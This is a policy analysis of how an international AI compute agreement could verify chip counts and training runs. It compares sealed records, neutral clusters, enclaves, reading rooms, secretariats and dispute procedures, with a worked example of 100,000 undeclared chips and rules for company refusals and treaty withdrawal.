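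Inspectors would also have to guard the building, because an employee could carry a model out on a disk. According to the paper, a demonstration device would probably take a small team of engineers a few months to build, but nobody had validated the design in hardware when the paper appeared in mid-2026.

A cruder method, which Scher and Thiergart consider especially promising, is to restrict traffic instead of analysing it. Operators could divide their chips into groups of, say, 128, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones between groups. Text for customers could still get through, but the groups could not easily exchange the data needed to train a large model together. Inspectors would have to see the cables, but they would not need access to the code. As developers get better at training over slow connections, the permitted links would have to become slower.

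### A data centre that both sides have inspected

Several of these methods need somewhere to process secret files without showing them to anyone. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, the AI governance researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed using a neutral cluster that both sides agree on. The developer would bring its code, data and checkpoints, and the cluster would repeat the segments the commission chose. Only a short answer, such as "match" or "no match", would leave the building. Afterwards, both sides would watch the staff erase or destroy the storage.

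Range proofs and similar mathematical methods could in principle replace such a building. They work well for adding up 50 numbers, but Shavit considered them too inefficient for checking a whole training run.

The cluster can be small, but both sides have to believe it contains no hidden transmitter or altered chip, and neither can supply all the equipment without arousing suspicion. A 2026 survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which the fingerprinting paper cites, concludes that no single inspection technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary who tampers with chips during design or manufacture. Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also listed secure clusters as unfinished work in 2025.

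A secure enclave is a protected part of a chip that even the machine's owner cannot look into. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes using enclaves for safety audits in which the developer hides its model from the auditor and the auditor hides its tests from the developer. Each can verify for itself which software is running. The protection depends on secret numbers that the manufacturer builds into each chip. It fails if those numbers leak or if the manufacturer misuses the keys with which it vouches for its chips.

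That may be acceptable between two American companies. But Intel and AMD make the paper's examples, and China might not want to entrust its developers' files to American firms. Scher and Thiergart also doubt that existing AI chips are secure enough against a well-resourced state.

### Reading rooms, pseudonyms and joint auditors

A commission that started work next year would mostly have to rely on people checking records in locked rooms. In a reading room, the national authority or the company keeps the records, and inspectors read them there without phones, cameras or storage devices. The hosts check any notes before the inspectors leave. Nuclear inspectors already examine sensitive design information on a state's premises in a similar way.

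Commitments make a reading room more useful because inspectors can check that they are reading the record the state sealed. The inspectors need a device they trust to calculate the hash, and the hosts need to be sure it does not copy the file. One solution is for the inspectors to bring two identical devices. The hosts choose one for the inspectors to use and take the other apart, and the device used on the record stays behind when the inspectors leave.

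Reading rooms are enough when the relevant facts are few and would do limited harm if an inspector remembered them. An inspector can compare a site's chip count, its electricity bills and the dates of a run with the declaration in an afternoon. Reading rooms are much less suitable for code, because an expert could remember a valuable idea after reading it once. They are useless for checking training data in full, because one person reading 250 words a minute would need almost 100,000 years to read the 17 trillion tokens in the previous section's example.

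Pseudonyms protect companies with almost no drawback. The national authority gives each developer a code number, uses that number at every site and keeps the list matching numbers to names. The commission can then add up each developer's activity across the country, which it needs to do to find a run split among several sites. The authority should also seal the developer's name inside each record, so that it cannot later assign an awkward run to a different company.

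Pseudonyms work if the rest of the record does not identify the developer. They may be enough in a country with 30 developers if the declaration omits addresses. If there are only three developers, everyone will know which is the largest, and a site's address often reveals who uses it. Pseudonyms are therefore better at keeping names out of leaked documents than at hiding developers from an intelligence service. The authority could instead give each entry a different number and reveal that two entries belong to the same developer only when the commission asks, much as Perry and Zhukov's system hides which entries concern the same warhead. That would give more privacy, but the commission could no longer add up a developer's work by itself.

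The last option is to have a small panel of auditors, approved by both states, read the records. Each state could choose one member, and the two could choose a third jointly. The panel would see the full file and report only whether it supports the declaration, along with the codes of the records it read, so that nobody could later substitute others. This suits a dispute over one suspicious run, when the commission needs an expert judgement about a log that the developer will not show to a foreign official.

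The auditors would need to know how to train large models, and most people with that knowledge work for companies that have a stake in the answer. Their governments might also question them afterwards, as the US government did with Americans on UNSCOM's teams. Auditors from a third country with no leading developer would reduce that risk, though they might be harder to find. Between allies, or where a leak would cost a company money but not affect the military balance, a panel that both sides trust could well be enough. A US–Chinese dispute over a model with military uses would put far more pressure on the panel's three members, and the two governments would probably want a physical measurement to compare with the panel's answer.

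## Deciding who sees which records and when

After identifying which records would settle a doubt, a drafter still has to specify in the reporting rule who receives them and when. Most of the options fall into four packages. In all four, the state declares its number of chips and its yearly compute, but what supports these totals differs. A secretariat here means a permanent staff that works for the commission and not for any member government.

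| Package | What it can detect | What it exposes | What it costs | What must exist first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Totals only | Large gaps between the total and outside evidence | A national figure, and sometimes the largest developer's share | A few officials in each country | Laws that make companies report, and sales figures from exporters |
| Sealed site records | False entries at the sites the commission opens, and site figures that do not add up to the total | The opened sites | Careful record-keeping and some visits | An agreed form, a hash function and a right to open records |
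| Secretariat | Also declared runs above the limit, and developers who split a run among sites | Every site and run, if a spy gets into the files | Expert staff, secure buildings and computers | A treaty body, a safe host country and staff whom all members trust |
| Full records to the other government | The most, because that government can add its own intelligence | Sites, runs and logs, to a rival | Little money, but a high price in secrets | Two governments willing to expose their leading companies |

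Sealing the records costs little more than declaring totals, because companies already keep most of the data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* estimates that storing the data a large model processes would add around 0.01% to the cost of processing it. The secretariat is a much bigger commitment, because its members would have to hire engineers and protect them from spies before it could accept any files.

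Giving full records to the other government detects the most, mainly because that government can compare them with all of its intelligence. Governments won't show some of that intelligence to a secretariat, for fear of revealing a source. If a secretariat receives the records instead, each member has to decide which tips to pass on, and a tip without the supporting intelligence ("look at this building") gives the staff little to judge.

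Some agreements need fewer records. If an agreement limits only the number of chips a country owns, disclosing records of training runs would expose companies for no purpose.

### How the recipient changes the choice

In a two-party commission, each government sees whatever the other submits. New START's Bilateral Consultative Commission, for example, consisted of US and Russian delegations. A US–Chinese commission set up the same way therefore could not use the secretariat package. In practice, the two governments would have to choose between totals, sealed records and a narrow version of full disclosure, such as a list of runs without logs.

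Such a commission can still be useful. The submarine rules under New START required the owner to copy a missile's identifier "directly on" its launcher, which proved awkward. In the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *New START BCC Plenary Statements (from BCC VI)* (2013), the two delegations agreed that a sign on a stand or cone next to the hatch would be enough. An AI agreement will produce hundreds of questions like this, and two delegations of experts can settle them quickly if both governments want the agreement to work.

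In a small club of, say, ten countries, the secretariat can also hold records that no member sees and report only whether they support the declaration. Requiring two employees from different countries to open each file together would make it harder for either of them to copy it for their own government. Members without spy satellites gain the most from this arrangement because they could do little with the raw records alone.

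Two rivals could use encryption to imitate a secretariat. Harack and colleagues describe files that nobody can read without a key from each side, and a variant in which a neutral party holds a third key. A drafter could let any two of the three key-holders open a record. The neutral party and the government that had doubts could then open it over the objection of the state that made it, so that state would have to trust the neutral party a good deal.

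### For and against an international institution

The strongest argument for an institution is that it outlasts the officials who create it. The Asia Society analysis attributes the collapse of the 2024 Geneva talks mainly to the use of generalist diplomats and White House officials without technical bodies to support them. A permanent staff would still know in five years why a country's chip count had changed. Harack and colleagues, who take no side on the question, think institutions are particularly valuable when three or more states have to follow complicated procedures together. A finding by engineers from several countries would also be harder to dismiss than an accusation by a rival.

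However, an institution has to keep its members' secrets while being open enough for them to trust it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that bodies like the IAEA and the OPCW have struggled to enforce agreements during geopolitical tension, that AI moves faster than diplomacy, and that companies may capture their regulator. The last risk seems serious here because a secretariat would have to recruit from the companies it checks. An institution founded now would also lack many of the technical checks described in the previous section.

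Trump's opposition to global regulation of AI also points to a two-party commission, at least at first. Treasury Secretary Bessent described the new dialogue with China as a way to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026).

A middle course is for member states to send teams of experts to assess one another, as members of the Financial Action Task Force do for rules on money laundering. This requires common standards and a small office, but the office needn't store company records.

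### A gap of 100,000 chips

If exporters report selling 1,000,000 chips to a country that declares 900,000, the missing 100,000 could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days at 40% utilisation. Counting them would also put the country over a cap of 950,000.

Either figure may be wrong. Exporters can count a chip twice if it passes through a distributor, or overlook a return, and a hostile exporter could invent sales to provoke an inspection. The commission should therefore question the exporters' governments as well as the buyer's, and it also needs the exporters' sales records, with serial numbers. Public estimates are too rough, since Koopmanschap and Barten report about 1.12 million chips that researchers can attribute to China but not to a specific owner.

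Under the totals-only package, the commission may ask the national authority to check its sum and explain the gap. The authority could answer that all 100,000 chips had broken, and the commission would have no individual entries to check.

Sealed site records help inspectors find the missing chips if they are at declared sites, but opening the records will never reveal chips in an undeclared warehouse. If the missing chips were spread evenly over 50 declared sites, each would hold 20,000 chips instead of the 18,000 recorded, and inspectors at almost any site could notice the difference.

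The commission can get round this by picking 200 serial numbers at random from the exporters' list and asking the national authority to account for each chip, either with a sealed site record or with an explanation. About 20 should belong to the missing tenth. The authority should identify sites by code number, because the addresses of some 180 randomly chosen chips would reveal nearly every data centre in the country. Inspectors would then ask to see a few of the chips, in case the authority had assigned a hidden chip to a real site.

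A secretariat with both lists could match the serial numbers itself. It would send the national authority the 100,000 that had no match and tell the members only how many there were. The authority would still have to answer, but the secretariat could question a company directly with an official present. If the other government had the full records, it would do the matching and could ask about any site. It might use the dispute to ask about sites of military interest, so the agreement should limit questions to the unmatched chips.

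Now suppose the authority offers four innocent explanations, and the commission tests them:

| Explanation | Chips claimed | Evidence to ask for | Chips confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay between shipment and installation | 40,000 | Shipping and customs papers, then the next declaration | 40,000 |
| Storage | 25,000 | The warehouse address, a count of crates and some serial numbers | 25,000 |
| Resale abroad | 20,000 | The buyer's name and a matching entry in that country's declaration | 12,000 |
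| Breakage | 15,000 | The broken chips or certificates of destruction | 5,000 |

Delay is the easiest to test. If the country imports 40,000 chips a month and takes a month to install them, the chips should appear in the next declaration. Storage is plausible only for short periods because 25,000 idle chips would be worth nearly $800 million at the 2025 price of about $31,000 for an H100. With totals only, the commission could roughly test delay against later declarations and resale against foreign ones, but it could not test storage or breakage.

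Resale is harder to trace when the buyer's country has not joined the agreement. Chips may also have gone directly to a foreign data centre without entering the country whose company bought them. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that since November 2026 the United States has required licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies based in the United States. The licence files would help American officials trace some of these chips, but not those shipped by exempt companies.

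The easiest way for a company to hide chips is to report them as broken, because nobody outside the company knows how many it scraps. The draft treaty from If Anyone Builds It addresses this by counting a broken chip as a working one until the agency has certified its destruction. This strict rule gives operators a reason to keep their scrap. The treaty also bans salvaging or reselling parts without permission.

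In the example, 18,000 chips remain unexplained. A random sample of 200 serial numbers would have a 97% chance of including at least one of them.

### From a query to a finding

A rule for such disputes could have five steps:

| Step | What should trigger it | Who must act | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query | A gap of 4,000 chips, or a credible tip | The national authorities on both sides of the sale | 30 days |
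| Corrected declaration | Either authority finds an error | That authority, with its reason and the old figure | With the answer to the query |
| Opening of chosen records | The gap remains, or an explanation has no documents behind it | The authority, for records the commission picks | 10 days |
| Inspection | An opened record conflicts with other evidence, the authority fails to open one, or evidence points to an undeclared site | The authority and the site's operator | 24 hours |
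| Finding | The inspection ends, or the state refuses it | The commission, or each government for itself | 30 days |

The threshold of 4,000 chips comes from the limit on runs. That many chips could perform about 5 × 10^25 FLOP in a year, half of what a forbidden run would need. The threshold is 0.4% of the exporters' total, and if the OPCW's experience with trade figures is any guide, most countries would have a gap larger than that in the early years. A query should therefore be routine and confidential. An inspection disrupts a business and implies suspicion, so it should require specific evidence as well as a gap.

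The If Anyone Builds It draft has shorter deadlines, with 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. Five days is too short to trace 100,000 chips through dozens of companies, but 30 days is too long if someone is using the chips, because the run in the example would finish in 29. The commission therefore needs a faster procedure for signs of a forbidden run in progress, with the five-day deadline and a right to go straight to inspection.

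That draft lets the agency's council approve surprise inspections by majority vote, up to 20 a year in any one country. The state must open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles that leave. Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the visit must approve the team, so the agency keeps lists of acceptable inspectors in advance. Moving thousands of chips out unnoticed in a day would be difficult, but deleting a log takes seconds, so the rule should require the operator to preserve its files from the first query onward.

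Two parties cannot decide by majority vote, so each would need the right to a fixed number of inspections a year, as under New START, but with some available for undeclared sites. There would also be no neutral judge to settle disputes. The two governments could at least record which facts they agreed on, to use as a starting point in the next dispute.

### When the evidence stays ambiguous

Even then, 18,000 chips may still be missing. They may have been carelessly scrapped, or they may be at a hidden site that could complete a 10^26 FLOP run in a little over five months. A commission that must choose between "compliant" and "violation" will probably sometimes be wrong, so it should also be able to record the question as unresolved.

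*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists several responses to ambiguous evidence. The commission could first ask for clarification, then investigate the suspicious company or site more intensively, for instance by sampling it more often. It could then ask for more intrusive checks than the agreement normally allows, such as letting more people read a record or having an automated test report more than yes or no. Even a few kilobytes of output might leak an algorithm, so these checks should come late. In an extreme case, the commission could demand that the operator switch off its chips during the investigation, though that would reveal nothing about chips at a hidden site.

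The paper also suggests partial penalties. Without them, a state could commit a series of small violations, each too uncertain to punish, that together amounted to a large one. The mildest version would add the 18,000 unexplained chips to the declared 900,000 until the state accounted for them. All 918,000 would then count toward the state's cap, so it would gain nothing by losing track of chips.

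This could punish honest states with poor records, and a rival could exploit it by raising doubts. That risk is acceptable when the penalty is only to count chips against a cap. Sanctions are too severe for that, so the commission should reserve them for cases in which independent kinds of evidence agree. The state that asks for a shutdown could also agree to pay for the lost time if investigators find nothing.

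### When a company refuses

A company may refuse to open a record that its government is willing to show. It might go to court or argue that the files belong to a foreign parent firm. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires national penalties for banned research but sets none for a company that withholds a record. A drafter should add them. Each state should also pass the necessary law before its first declaration, because passing a new one would take far longer than the 10 days allowed for opening a record.

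If the developer rents its chips, the government can also act through the data-centre operator. It can demand the operator's own bills, power readings and customer files instead of the developer's records, and it can order the operator to cut the developer off. At $2 per chip-hour, leaving 20,000 chips idle would cost almost $1 million a day, which would give most developers a stronger reason to comply than a fine at the end of a long trial.

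The state should remain responsible to the other parties. If a company's refusal excused its government, a government with something to hide could ask a friendly company to refuse. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that states could presume a violation when a party won't cooperate, as they do in nuclear non-proliferation, or treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation.

When a company refuses to produce a record, the procedural label is fairer at first. If the government had already cut off the chips in question, the commission could give it 60 days to produce the record or equivalent evidence. If the government missed the deadline or left the chips running, the commission would treat the case as the state's own refusal. If the developer is foreign, its files may be in another country. That country's authority should then have to obtain them, while the host country supplies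 the operator's records.

### When a party leaves

States usually reserve the right to leave a treaty. The If Anyone Builds It draft requires 12 months' notice, during which the departing state must give up its large chip clusters or disable them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) recommends four months, about as long as the fastest construction of a large data centre so far. Most of the 86 agreements Finke uses for comparison require longer notice. The five steps above take about 70 days, so even four months would be enough to finish an open dispute. But Russia gave no notice when it suspended New START, so an AI agreement also needs rules for data that work when a state stops taking part without notice.

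Totals create no problem, since nobody needs them back. With sealed records, the commission would have only the few records it had opened and a code that reveals nothing. The state would keep the rest, and the other side could no longer open them while the state was away. If the state returned two years later, it could still prove that the old records had not changed.

Full records cannot be recovered once another government has them. That government could return every disk and still have copies, and its analysts would remember what they had read. An agreement can forbid it to use or publish the data after a suspension, but nobody could confirm that it had deleted its copies.

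A secretariat can do better if it controls copying from the start. Harack and colleagues describe a data centre in a neutral country that both sides guard, where each side might reserve the right to wipe or destroy every device with memory if someone attacked the building. A drafter could extend that right to cover a suspension. Observers could watch the destruction, but this would prove only that the known copies were gone.

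Encryption offers more protection. If every stored file needs a key from each side, a departing state can destroy its own key and make all the encrypted copies unreadable, including any that a spy has taken, without having to trust anyone's word that the files were deleted. This works only if no one else has a copy of the key and the neutral party's spare is not enough to open the files, so the parties would have to give up the arrangement in which any two of three key-holders can open a record. Anything already decrypted would remain exposed.

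A state that was about to be caught could use its right to destroy evidence to protect itself. The agreement should therefore suspend this right while a query is open and treat any destruction during that time as a refusal to open the record. The commission should also keep the codes of the destroyed files, so that the state can't later produce a cleaner version.

Parties may disagree about whether one of them has left the agreement, as the United States and Russia did over New START. Finke notes that the United Nations does not recognise North Korea's withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The rule on data should therefore depend on a fact that nobody can dispute, such as a declaration that is 60 days late. At that point the secretariat would block all access to the files, and after a further year without a declaration it would destroy them.

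The commission could also destroy its copy of an opened record as soon as the query closes, and leave the original with the company or the national authority. It would then have little to delete later.
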